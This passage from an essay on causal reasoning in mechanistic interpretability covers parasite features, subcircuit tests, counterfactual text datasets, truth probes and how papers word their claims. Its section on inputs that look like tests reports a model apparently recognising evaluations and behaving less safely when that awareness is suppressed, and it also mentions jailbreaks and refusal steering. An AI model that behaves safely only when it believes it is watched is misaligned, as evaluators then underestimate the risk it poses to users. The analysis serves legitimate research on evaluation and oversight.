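Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem in the paper that described the pair-comparing network. They agree that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the interventions match, since the map gives the researcher control over the network. But they think that not every such claim explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just how it handles a fixed list of inputs. A contrived map doesn't help them predict this. If a child compares shapes and faces by a general method, for example, we expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. Geiger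 and colleagues think researchers should choose which maps to permit based on what they want to explain, and that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks.

They also remark that reversible networks could not learn the required maps. That fits the results for only one algorithm in the experiments, which first copies one of the inputs and scored about 50 per cent throughout. The difficulty of learning these maps is therefore a weak defence against the theorem.

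### Linear maps can mislead too

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, and in language models the case for this restriction is partly empirical. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while a powerful non-linear map scored nearly perfectly from the beginning.

But linear maps can also create a mechanism that is not there. Suppose that a unit g is −1 after "the man" and +1 after "the woman", and that nothing later in the network reads it. Another unit, n, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive ones "are". Both phrases are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now describe the layer with the coordinates

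u = g, w = n − g

For "the man", u is −1 and w is 0. If we replace u with +1, its value for "the woman", and keep w at 0, then transforming back gives n = w + u = 1, and the verb becomes "are". Gender now appears to control whether the verb is plural, but only because we held w fixed. If we held n fixed instead, changing g would have no effect.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call this kind of variable a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a rotation can also do so under stricter conditions.

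They found one in Pythia 1B, linking the subject's gender to the number of the verb, a rule that no speaker of English follows. Their other main example is more worrying because researchers had proposed it in good faith. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B does the same, swapping in the "carry" value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates found one.

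Sutter and colleagues ablated those two coordinates to test whether the model uses them. Accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with about 99.1 per cent when they ablated random pairs of coordinates. They note that backup components could in principle hide a real contribution. In a second check, which does not have this problem, they moved prompts across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated prompts with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.

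The interchange score is based only on edits made in the explanation's own coordinates, so an explanation can predict the result of every swap it covers and still fail on other edits.

### One network taken through every stage

The blog series "Which Circuit is it?" compared candidate subcircuits of a single network by observation, then by intervention, then by what it calls counterfactuals. A subcircuit consists of some of the network's neurons and some of the connections between them. The network computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* reports that several choices of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and that each came in several variants with different connections. The two leading choices were numbered 34 and 44.

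| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the four inputs | Several subcircuits perfect |
| Outputs on noisy inputs, and on unusual ones such as (0, 10) | Small differences, no clear winner |
| Editing neurons inside the subcircuit, normal values | 34 slightly ahead of 44 |
| Editing neurons inside the subcircuit, extreme values | Most subcircuits pass |
| Editing neurons outside the subcircuit, normal values | 34 and 44 both pass |
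| Editing neurons outside the subcircuit, extreme values | All subcircuits fail |
| Transplants that test sufficiency and necessity | Several subcircuits perfect |
| Transplants that test completeness and independence | 34 alone has the highest score |
| The same transplants on the variants of 34 | All variants tied |

The extreme edits inside the subcircuit were uninformative, probably because the neurons' activation function flattens out at large values, so different subcircuits ended up in the same state. The failures outside it are more informative. A subcircuit is supposed to contain everything relevant, so the neurons it excludes should not affect the result. Setting those neurons to normal values hardly changed the result, but setting them to extreme values changed it for every candidate.

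The transplants are activation patches between a clean run and a corrupted one. Sufficiency and necessity measure the effect of patching the subcircuit, while completeness and independence measure the effect of patching the rest of the network. A subcircuit is complete if restoring the rest of the network to its clean values does not bring back the clean output, and independent if corrupting the rest does not destroy that output. Only completeness and independence singled out subcircuit 34.

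The last stage succeeded because it made different edits, changing everything around the subcircuit at once. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* credits the result to counterfactuals, which it finds better at telling explanations apart than observation or intervention alone. This overstates the role of the ladder's rungs, because when the input is known, we can answer both the interventional and the counterfactual question by rerunning the network with the same edit.

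The variants probably tie for a similar reason. They contain the same neurons and differ only in their connections. A transplant copies neuron activations, so it does the same thing to each variant. The post concludes that methods based on activations may have reached their limit, and proposes studying the weights instead. Another option is to change what one neuron receives from another along a single connection, leaving its other inputs alone, and this network has only ten connections to try.

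The rankings also depended on training. The network in the table had learned from noisy inputs. In another network, trained with almost no noise, subcircuit 44 withstood noise better than subcircuit 47, but 47 did better on inputs far outside the usual range. The observational tests showed more differences between the candidates but still gave no reason to prefer one.

### Can they all be correct?

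Perhaps we should not expect a single explanation. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. A statement about the algorithm does not conflict with one about the hardware. In the XOR network, "c and d together hold the answer" and "c holds OR and d holds AND" are compatible in the same way, because the coarser first description follows from the second.

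Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, yet propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is meant to exclude explanations that seem to disagree only because they describe the network at different levels. Their 159 placements are all proposed descriptions of the algorithm, so a difference in level doesn't explain their disagreement.

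Still, placements that are incompatible by this definition need not contradict each other. If two of them predict the result of the same physical edit to the same run, and both have perfect scores on a complete set of tests, then both predictions came true and so were identical. The two can disagree only about edits or inputs that the tests did not include, or about which of them should be called *the* algorithm. More reruns can settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second. Méloux and colleagues compare the second to the choice between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and predict the same observations.

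It is therefore reasonable to say that two explanations describe different levels when someone can show how one follows from the other. This doesn't apply to the carry variable in Llama. The model adds almost as well without that variable, so the variable is not a coarser description of how the model adds.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic that each network has a single idealised explanation of its behaviour, made up of its internal computations. They judge a proposed explanation by how closely its intermediate steps match the activations at each layer, which would reject many explanations that only reproduce the output. A complete copy of the network would match perfectly without explaining anything, so they also ask that an explanation compress the network in a way that helps people understand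 it. Different people may find different compressions helpful, so there may be several useful explanations even if there is only one idealised explanation.

### A microprocessor with every transistor on record

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that researchers know everything about a network at the lowest level and still do not understand it. Jonas and Kording had already created the same situation on purpose in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They could record every transistor and repeat any run exactly.

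"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which a chip's transistors were disabled one at a time while it ran three video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. A researcher who didn't know how chips work might conclude that the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong were specifically for that game. The causal finding is correct, since the game did fail without them, but the interpretation is wrong because the transistors perform simple general operations that this game happened to need.

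One objection is that a chip is a poor model of a brain, which is noisy and far more parallel. Jonas and Kording acknowledged these differences, but the objection is weaker for artificial networks, which, like the simulated chip, allow complete records and exact reruns. A better objection is that the experiment tested routine methods applied without much of a hypothesis. Engineers understand the 6502, so complete access does not prevent understanding. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors formed an adder could feed it numbers and check the sums. But engineers also designed the chip and knew which concepts to look for, whereas nobody designed the algorithms in a trained network.

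### Judging an explanation by the questions it answers

Researchers can make progress without deciding which explanation is true by stating what an explanation is for. In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a surrogate model, which is simpler than the network and stands in for it in answering a stated distribution of causal queries. The researcher specifies which questions to ask, on which inputs and how often, and scores the explanation by its answers.

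In the XOR network, the choice of queries can change a reading's score. If all the queries concern ordinary runs, the final-answer reading of unit c scores 100 per cent. If they are all swaps of c alone, with every pair of inputs equally common, it scores 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent. With half of each, it scores about 84 per cent. The OR reading scores 100 per cent in all three cases. The coarse description of c and d together correctly predicts every swap of the pair but makes no prediction about swapping c alone, so whether it is good enough depends on whether anyone needs that prediction.

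When the data do not identify a single explanation, a method that reports only one hides the uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues attribute several familiar failures to this lack of identifiability. Two explanations that fit equally well can diverge on new data, a small change in the method can change which one it returns, and a false explanation is more likely to fit by chance when there are more to choose from.

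This seems the most useful response to the counting results, because it turns a vague dispute about mechanisms into a list of predictions. People still have to argue about what belongs on the list, since a researcher can raise the score of a weak explanation by asking mostly easy questions. The sum of two activations, for example, scored higher because the doubtful value was rarely tested. Readers who wanted to know what algorithm a network *really* uses will also feel that their question is unanswered.

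### Models that share a history

Explanations that pass all three kinds of test can still support firm predictions if they all agree on the questions that matter. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They call two explanations history-equivalent if both produce the observed state, each with its own functions and exogenous values. Such explanations may lead to different predictions about interventions.

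More observation provably cannot settle a disagreement between explanations about combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose two candidates fit the data but disagree on 40 per cent of the permitted interventions. Any choice based on those data will be wrong about at least 20 per cent of the permitted interventions if the candidate less favourable to that choice is true. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not lower that figure.

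Their alternative is to find the intervention that needs the fewest resources among those on which the remaining candidates disagree, carry it out, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result. The procedure stops when no intervention within a chosen resource limit separates the survivors. If one of the original candidates was true, every survivor then correctly predicts the result of every intervention within the limit, so one can pick any of them.

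Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on networks that take three handwritten digits as input. One digit is a pointer that selects the left or the right digit, and the network reports whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the images available to the auditor, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network that uses colour gives the same answers as one that uses shape. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. On images with a single digit recoloured or replaced, their answers differed from the shape-based answer 26 per cent of the time.

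The audit covered 18 networks with 10 images each, and allowed a small tolerance in the predicted outputs. When it intervened by changing the images, it needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Their total size was 4.0, where the size of a recolouring is the change in the digit's hue, compared with 33.9 for interventions chosen at random. In the 1,728 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates, every resulting guarantee was correct.

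Three of the networks broke that condition. In every candidate explanation, a certain unit determined which digit the network selected, but these networks used a separate pathway instead. The audit ran only tests on which the candidates disagreed, and they all agreed about this unit. When the auditor could edit the unit and the cost limit was high, 97 per cent of the runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69 per cent of the false guarantees. Random probing from the start did better, rejecting all the candidates in 97 per cent of runs, because it sometimes edited the unit on which they agreed.

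## How the inputs studied relate to the world

An investigator can learn from the weights that a digit classifier in that audit responds to colour, but not why colour and size went together in the training images, or whether they will in the next batch. A third account of the ladder starts from the fact that the investigator knows the network's equations, but nobody has written down the equations of the process that produces its inputs. On this account, the distinctions between Pearl's rungs still apply as usual to any claim that refers to the world.

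Suppose the input is a text T. Some fact W about the world and many other circumstances U shape it, and the network turns it into an output S:

T ← g(W, U), S ← f(T)

Full access to a network supplies f, which maps text to S, but not g, which maps the world W and background factors U to text. The function g covers how people live and what they write about it, and most of U is unrecorded. To find out what S would have been if W had been different, an investigator first needs the text that would have existed in that case. Running the network once on that text then gives S. The causal hierarchy theorem applies to g just as it applies to the causes of a disease, so observational data generally cannot determine what that text would have been without further assumptions.

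### What changes when the inputs change

Even claims about the network alone can depend on where its inputs come from. For example, the XOR network could receive inputs from either of two populations. The input (0, 1) makes up 70 per cent of cases in population A, and (1, 1) makes up 70 per cent in population B. In both populations, the other three inputs make up 10 per cent each.

| Quantity | Population A | Population B |
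|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs equal to 1 among recorded runs with b = 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Share of outputs equal to 1 after setting b to 1 in every run | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average effect of setting b to 1 rather than 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Output on the input (1, 0) after setting b to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average effect of b changes sign between the two columns, even though the weights are the same. Only the last row, the result of one edited run, is the same in both.

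For numerical edits to a known input, the usual order of difficulty reverses, since only the average requires the input distribution. But the single case is easy partly because the answer is so narrow. Suppose a prompt gets a model to comply with a harmful request, and an investigator finds a change to the activations that would have made the model refuse. Joshi and colleagues, who give this example, point out that the result holds for that run and does not extend to other prompts without further assumptions.

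*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. Removing a tested head did damage, a probe could decode the relevant information, and restoring the head's activation on the same prompt repaired the damage. These results did not imply that the head's computation would transfer cleanly to another prompt. This negative finding held for two forms of the task in Qwen models, but the test on a Llama model was invalid, so the finding may not apply to other models.

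### A network that scores job applications

Some questions about a single case are still hard. Suppose a network scores job applications, and someone asks whether it would have scored a man called James lower if he had been a woman. Answering this could mean changing an activation, changing the name in the text, or working out what the application would have said if James had been a woman.

Answering the last version takes a causal model of applicants. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, wrote one in order to test explanation methods. They based it loosely on employment statistics and do not claim that it matches the real labour market. For an applicant whose race has the code 0, two of its equations are

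education ← round(0.4 × (gender + age group) + e)
experience ← round(0.5 × age group + 0.3 × education + w)

where gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and e and w stand for everything else that affects the two outcomes. Let James be in age group 1 (33 to 44), with e = 0.8 and w = 0.45. His education comes to 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. His experience comes to 1.55, which also rounds to 2, meaning 11 to 25 years. With gender set to 0 and the rest unchanged, education is 1.2 and experience 1.25. Both round to 1, so the woman has a bachelor's degree and 6 to 10 years of experience.

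Now suppose an imaginary network computes

score = 30 + 10 × education + 10 × experience + 4m + 2k

where m and k are activations that equal 1 when the name is typically a man's and 0 otherwise.

| Question | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What did James get? | Nothing | 76 |
| What if m had been 0? | One activation | 72 |
| What if the name had been Emily? | Both activations that respond to the name | 70 |
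| What if the applicant had been a woman? | The name, the degree and the years of experience | 50 |

Two reruns answer the questions about m and the name without any knowledge of the labour market. The last answer depends on the equations for education and experience, and on James's values of e and w. Someone who had only his application could not work out e, because his master's degree is compatible with any e from 0.7 up to 1.7. If e was below 1.1, the woman would have had a bachelor's degree, and otherwise she would have had a master's too. Abduction is therefore nontrivial here, as it was for the patient who died.

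If the network ignored names, changing the name would have no effect, but the woman would still score 20 points less than the man. Swapping names tests whether the network treats identical qualifications differently. The counterfactual also includes the effect of whatever made the qualifications differ. An employer and a critic might reasonably disagree about which of these to judge the network by, and examining the weights can't resolve that disagreement.

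The name swap does not necessarily isolate the effect of gender, because "Emily" may also suggest a certain age or social class. The rerun measures the exact effect of changing that string of letters, but attributing the effect to gender requires an assumption about how people get their names.

The rungs of Pearl's ladder apply to the applicants in the usual way. A company's files can show whether women score lower on average, but finding out how scores would change if a scholarship put everyone through a master's degree would take an experiment or causal assumptions. Even a large experiment would not show what a particular applicant would have written if their life had gone differently.

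### Changing the history instead of cutting it off

When people imagine a change, they often imagine its causes changing too, rather than an intervention. For example, they might reason that if James had only a bachelor's degree, he would probably have been younger. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a general definition of this reasoning within structural causal models. A backtracking counterfactual changes the exogenous variables and leaves every function in place, so the imagined event comes about through the model's usual causal mechanisms.

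Their example has three variables:

X ← U_X, Y ← X + U_Y, Z ← X + Y + U_Z

Suppose someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, which implies U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1, and asks what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Under backtracking, Y is 3 because U_X, U_Y or both had different values, and many combinations are possible. If U_Y had been 2, X would still be 1 and Z would be 3. If U_X had been 2 instead, X would be 2 and Z would be 4. If both had been 1.5, Z would be 3.5.

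To choose among the histories, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability P_B(U* | U), which states how likely each alternative setting U* is, given the actual setting U. Usually it favours settings close to the actual one. If it lets U_X and U_Y vary around their actual values with normal distributions of variance σ_X² and σ_Y², and r = σ_X²/σ_Y², the expected value of Z is

3 + r/(1 + r)

This is 3.5 when both are equally free to change, and it approaches 3 or 4 when only one of them is. The calculation is exact, but whoever asks the question chooses P_B.

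Applied to a neural network, a backtracking counterfactual is about which other input would have produced the counterfactual activation. Suppose the copy network receives the input (1, 1) and, as before, the two input bits match in 90 per cent of cases. If b had been 0, x2 must have been 0, but x1 could have been either value. If P_B favours changing as few bits as possible, x1 stays at 1 and so does the output. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also allow P_B to equal the ordinary input distribution, regardless of the actual input. Then x1 is 0 in 90 per cent of the cases with x2 = 0, so the output is 1 with probability 0.1. This is P(Y = 1 | b = 0), a quantity on the lowest rung, which can be estimated from recordings of ordinary runs even though the question is phrased as a counterfactual.

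However, such counterfactuals reveal little about mechanisms. According to a theorem in the same paper, two models give identical backtracking answers whenever each setting of the exogenous variables produces the same values in both. Like recordings, backtracking answers therefore cannot distinguish the copy network from one that ignores a. A backtracking question may also have no answer, as when it supposes x1 = 1 and a = 0, because no input produces both values.

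Von Kügelgen and colleagues present backtracking as a complement to interventions. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when thinking about the causes of an imagined event, while most did not when thinking about its effects. The distinction matters for explaining automated decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan needs an intervention, since raising their income would also change their savings. Backtracking may better explain why the bank refused, by describing a realistic applicant whom it would have accepted. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also suggest backtracking for studies of fairness, because some researchers dispute that race or gender can be a cause in the interventional sense.

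Changing James's degree produces a different person under each method. An intervention keeps him a man aged 33 to 44 and lowers his education to a bachelor's degree. In the equations above, backtracking could reach the same degree by making him younger, making him a woman or lowering e. Judging which of these is most likely requires knowledge of applicants, not of the network.

### Measuring the effect of real-world concepts

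Researchers have tried to measure such effects by producing the missing texts. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote them as they would have read if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and everything else the same. This gave 15,089 texts, including the originals, and five people rated each from one to five stars. The individual effect of a concept on a classifier is the difference between the classifier's outputs on two versions of the same review that differ in that concept.

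For BERT, the older language model from the probing experiments, the average changes in stars were:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues considered the two columns well aligned, although BERT's figure for service is 45 per cent too high. They also tested whether methods for explaining classifiers could predict the individual effects. Most did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the classifier's outputs on the two reviews.

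The instruction to keep everything else the same relies on a strong assumption about the world, because a diner who had a terrible meal might also have been less patient with the waiter. The workers' texts are edits that people find natural, and nobody can check them against the reviews the diners would really have written.

Toker and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the world as well. In *LIBERTy*, a known causal model generates each person's traits, and GPT-4o turns them into a text at temperature 0, using a recorded template and some personal background. To produce a counterfactual, they keep all the recorded noise, change one trait, recompute the traits that depend on it and have GPT-4o write the text again. This is Pearl's three-step procedure, but the noise doesn't have to be inferred because it was recorded. The datasets contain applications, interviews with nurses about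 violence at work, and descriptions of symptoms.

The change of method reversed a result from CEBaB, where asking a language model to edit the text had predicted concept effects better than searching for a similar real text. In *LIBERTy*, where an error of 0 is perfect, editing had an average error of 0.55 and the best search method 0.34. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit the way people do, which doesn't help when the correct text follows from a causal model they haven't seen. On the job applications, telling the editing model which other traits should be free to change as a result of the edit didn't help. Its error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 when it was told to keep all other traits fixed.

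They also report that GPT-4o reacts unusually little to demographic traits, and attribute this to training meant to reduce bias. The evidence is mixed. On job applications, changing the applicant's gender moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.208 on their scale, compared with a true effect of 0.369 in the causal model. But gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it, so GPT-4o may have given those factors less weight instead. In the interviews with nurses, race moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.724, more than for any of the other four models and more than the true effect of 0.484.

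Other recent work edits the text without modelling where it came from. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) started with mostly real conversations between users and chatbots. An AI agent looked for surprising answers and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short program whose function had parameters called "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". This test gives good evidence about what the model responds to, and it doesn't require a theory of why programmers choose misleading names.

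Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether tools that read activations help predict which edits will matter. A predictor that could use any of three such tools did no better than one that saw only the conversation. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The predictor was not allowed to edit anything, so the result is not evidence against interventions on activations.

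*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) infers a causal graph from edited texts. In its example, a language model rewrites a sentence about a papaya so that the fruit is firm, and the method accepts the new text if the intended concept changes and few others do. The resulting graph describes how concepts occur together in the language model's texts, which may not match how papayas ripen.

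### Carrying an effect to another population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal effect transportable from one population to another if experiments in the first and observations in the second are enough to determine the effect in the second. They use selection diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark where the populations may differ, and give procedures for deciding, before collecting data, whether a transfer is justified. They complain that researchers prefer to list threats to generalisation and seldom state the assumptions that would permit it.

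For effects inside a fixed network, the diagram is simple. The layers are the same everywhere, so only the inputs can differ. In the XOR network, setting b to 1 rather than 0 raises the output by 1 when x1 = 0 and lowers it by 1 when x1 = 1. Someone who learned this in population A needs only the share of each kind of input in population B, which is 0.2 and 0.8:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

This matches the earlier table and required no experiments in population B. With a language model, it is hard to know which properties of a prompt play the role of x1 and how common they are in the new population. When the available information does not determine the answer, it may still narrow the range of possible answers, and Park and Lee derive bounds for such cases. Joshi and colleagues attribute many failed model edits to unexamined assumptions about transport, and ask whether researchers could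 predict which prompts an edit will work on before making it.

Naming a feature after something in the world requires a second kind of transport. If researchers call a direction in the activations "truth", they imply that it also tracks whether statements are true in texts they have not tried. This claim involves g as well as f. A simple statement such as "Paris is in France" is true exactly when the city and the country belong together. A direction that tracked only this match would classify all such statements correctly but misclassify every negated one, such as "Paris is not in France".

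*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on the simplest factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they gave reversed answers on negated statements, with a score close to 0, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements handled the negated ones well. This would be expected if early layers represent whether the subject and the attribute in a statement match, and later layers combine that with the "not", but the probe scores alone don't establish this.

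*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested more kinds of truth in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for five types of truth also worked on one another's data, but a probe trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on those five types. Another probe, trained on a kind of lying that the paper calls "expectation inverted", scored only 0.28 on them. A probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere, so the failures of the narrow probes do not rule out a general truth direction, but they show that a high score on one kind of statement is weak support for calling a direction "truth".

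Interventions need the same check. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searched two generations of Gemma models for features involved in translation. Of 22 features that passed a strict test for discovery, only one had robust causal effects across languages. However exact each rerun was, the evidence did not support calling the other 21 "translation features".

### Inputs that look like tests

Safety tests are also a population of inputs, and researchers want to apply their results to real use. This is difficult if a model can tell tests from real use, as Claude 4.5 apparently could in the Anthropic evaluation described earlier, where suppressing its awareness of being tested increased unsafe behaviour.

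Tests can greatly understate unsafe behaviour when a model responds differently to them. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 8 per cent of the conversations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it classifies 95 per cent of test prompts as tests, its rate of unsafe behaviour in testing will be 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per cent. If it classifies 5 per cent of real conversations as tests, its rate in use will be 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 per cent. Every test result is correct, but running more of the same tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.4 per cent rate.

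Steering can show that behaviour depends on something like recognition. It does not directly show how often that behaviour occurs in real use, because the steering vector may change more than recognition, and real conversations differ from tests in other ways that could matter. Testing on recorded conversations brings the inputs closer to real use, as long as nothing reveals that they are being replayed. But neither past conversations nor the model's weights can establish what users will ask in the future.

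## Whether the ladder still grades evidence about networks

Some researchers want to use the ladder as a standard for reporting results. Authors would assign rungs to their evidence and their conclusion, then weaken the conclusion if its rung is higher. Joshi and colleagues recommend this for interpretability papers because they think many findings fail to generalise after authors claim more than their experiments established. The rule assumes that a higher rung means stronger evidence, which is doubtful for a system in which one rerun can answer questions on both upper rungs.

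### A model that refuses harmful requests

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the standard with refusal and with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

| Rung | Evidence | Conclusion it permits | Conclusion it does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
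| Intervention | Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the result holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a change to the activations leads to refusal | In this run, the change would have caused refusal | The same change works on other inputs |

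The first row is sound advice, since unit b in the copy network predicts the output without affecting it. But the permitted conclusion narrows from a rate over many prompts in the second row to a single run in the third. The second row rules out concluding that a mechanism is the only one, or that it will work against new jailbreaks. One edited run can't establish either conclusion, so moving up to the third rung doesn't help a researcher who wants them.

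### The wording of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals to find out how often wording goes beyond evidence. They placed each claim on the ladder twice, once by its method and once by its wording.

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, attention patterns, records of active features | "predicts", "is decodable" |
| Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
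| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

The gap is the wording's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if that is negative. One claim was purely conceptual and received no score. Of the other 185 claims, 99 had a positive gap (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 per cent). The gap was one rung in 76 cases, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". It was two rungs in 23 cases, as when a paper reports a successful probe and says that the model "encodes" something. Gaps were as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

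The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made these classifications with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, also classified the same claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for both the wording's rung and the gap. The wording's rung fell short of the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance for substantial agreement on both rungs. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent across models. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9 per cent of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt.

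Joshi and colleagues call this a pilot study and warn against citing it as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The study measures what a reader could take the words to mean, whatever the authors intended. The annotators treated "may encode" like "encodes", and "the circuit" may only mean the circuit the authors found. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions lowers the share to 47.0 per cent. The models may also share biases from similar training data, so their agreement checks consistency but does not show that the classifications are correct.

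The scoring has a more basic problem. The annotators put the methods behind 36 claims on the lowest rung, those behind 150 on the middle rung and none on the top rung, so any claim with a top-rung verb automatically counted as a gap. The top rung also combines several different things, including results about a single run, necessity, uniqueness and what a network represents. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues say that failing to establish uniqueness is not a mismatch between rungs. Their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim, which would remove the gap from a probing study that uses "encodes".

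This matters most for the one-rung gaps. Joshi and colleagues dispute the case for merging the upper two rungs, but if it is right, researchers who patch activations on known prompts already have counterfactual evidence. They could close the gap by reporting each prompt separately, without adding any support for claims about "the circuit". The two-rung gaps are more informative, because an accurate probe can't establish that a network uses what the probe detects. Of the 36 claims based on observation alone, 23 used top-rung wording.

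### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (May 2026) proposed a different standard in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. For instance, someone who patches a circuit may be assuming that the circuit includes every causal path, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant path, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu checked ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (tools that break activations down into features), causal abstraction and probing.

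| Question | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | Explicit claim with a basis: 0; explicit without one: 2; implicit: 8 |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | In a section of their own: 0; partly: 6; no: 4 |
| Does the paper include a test that could refute the claim? | Yes: 0; sensitivity analysis only: 3; no: 7 |
| Does the paper offer a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | Yes: 5; partly: 3; no: 2 |

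Lin and Liu focus on the last question and argue that a good score is not enough to identify a mechanism. They cite Makelov and colleagues, who patched what seemed to be the direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour, but found that activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect. Makelov and colleagues' paper is one of the two that kept scores and assumptions separate, and both mainly criticised existing methods.

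Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers using only the abstracts and details such as the title and venue. They found no section devoted to assumptions, but this material would rarely reveal one. They agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Either 19 or 26 of the papers offered a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

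The proposal borrows from econometrics, where researchers state assumptions they often can't check, such as the assumption that treating one person doesn't affect another's outcome. Researchers with full access to a network can check more. For example, they can record whether later neurons leave their usual range after a patch. Liu and Chen did this with their planted pathways, although the test missed unnatural combinations of activations. Lin and Liu ask researchers not only to list their assumptions but also to give, for each core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what result would count against it.

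### One exact run or an average over many

Wu and Wang class any quantity about one individual as counterfactual, the ladder's top rung, so ranking evidence by rung can put a single edited run above an average over a thousand prompts. The average is often better evidence of how a network generally works.

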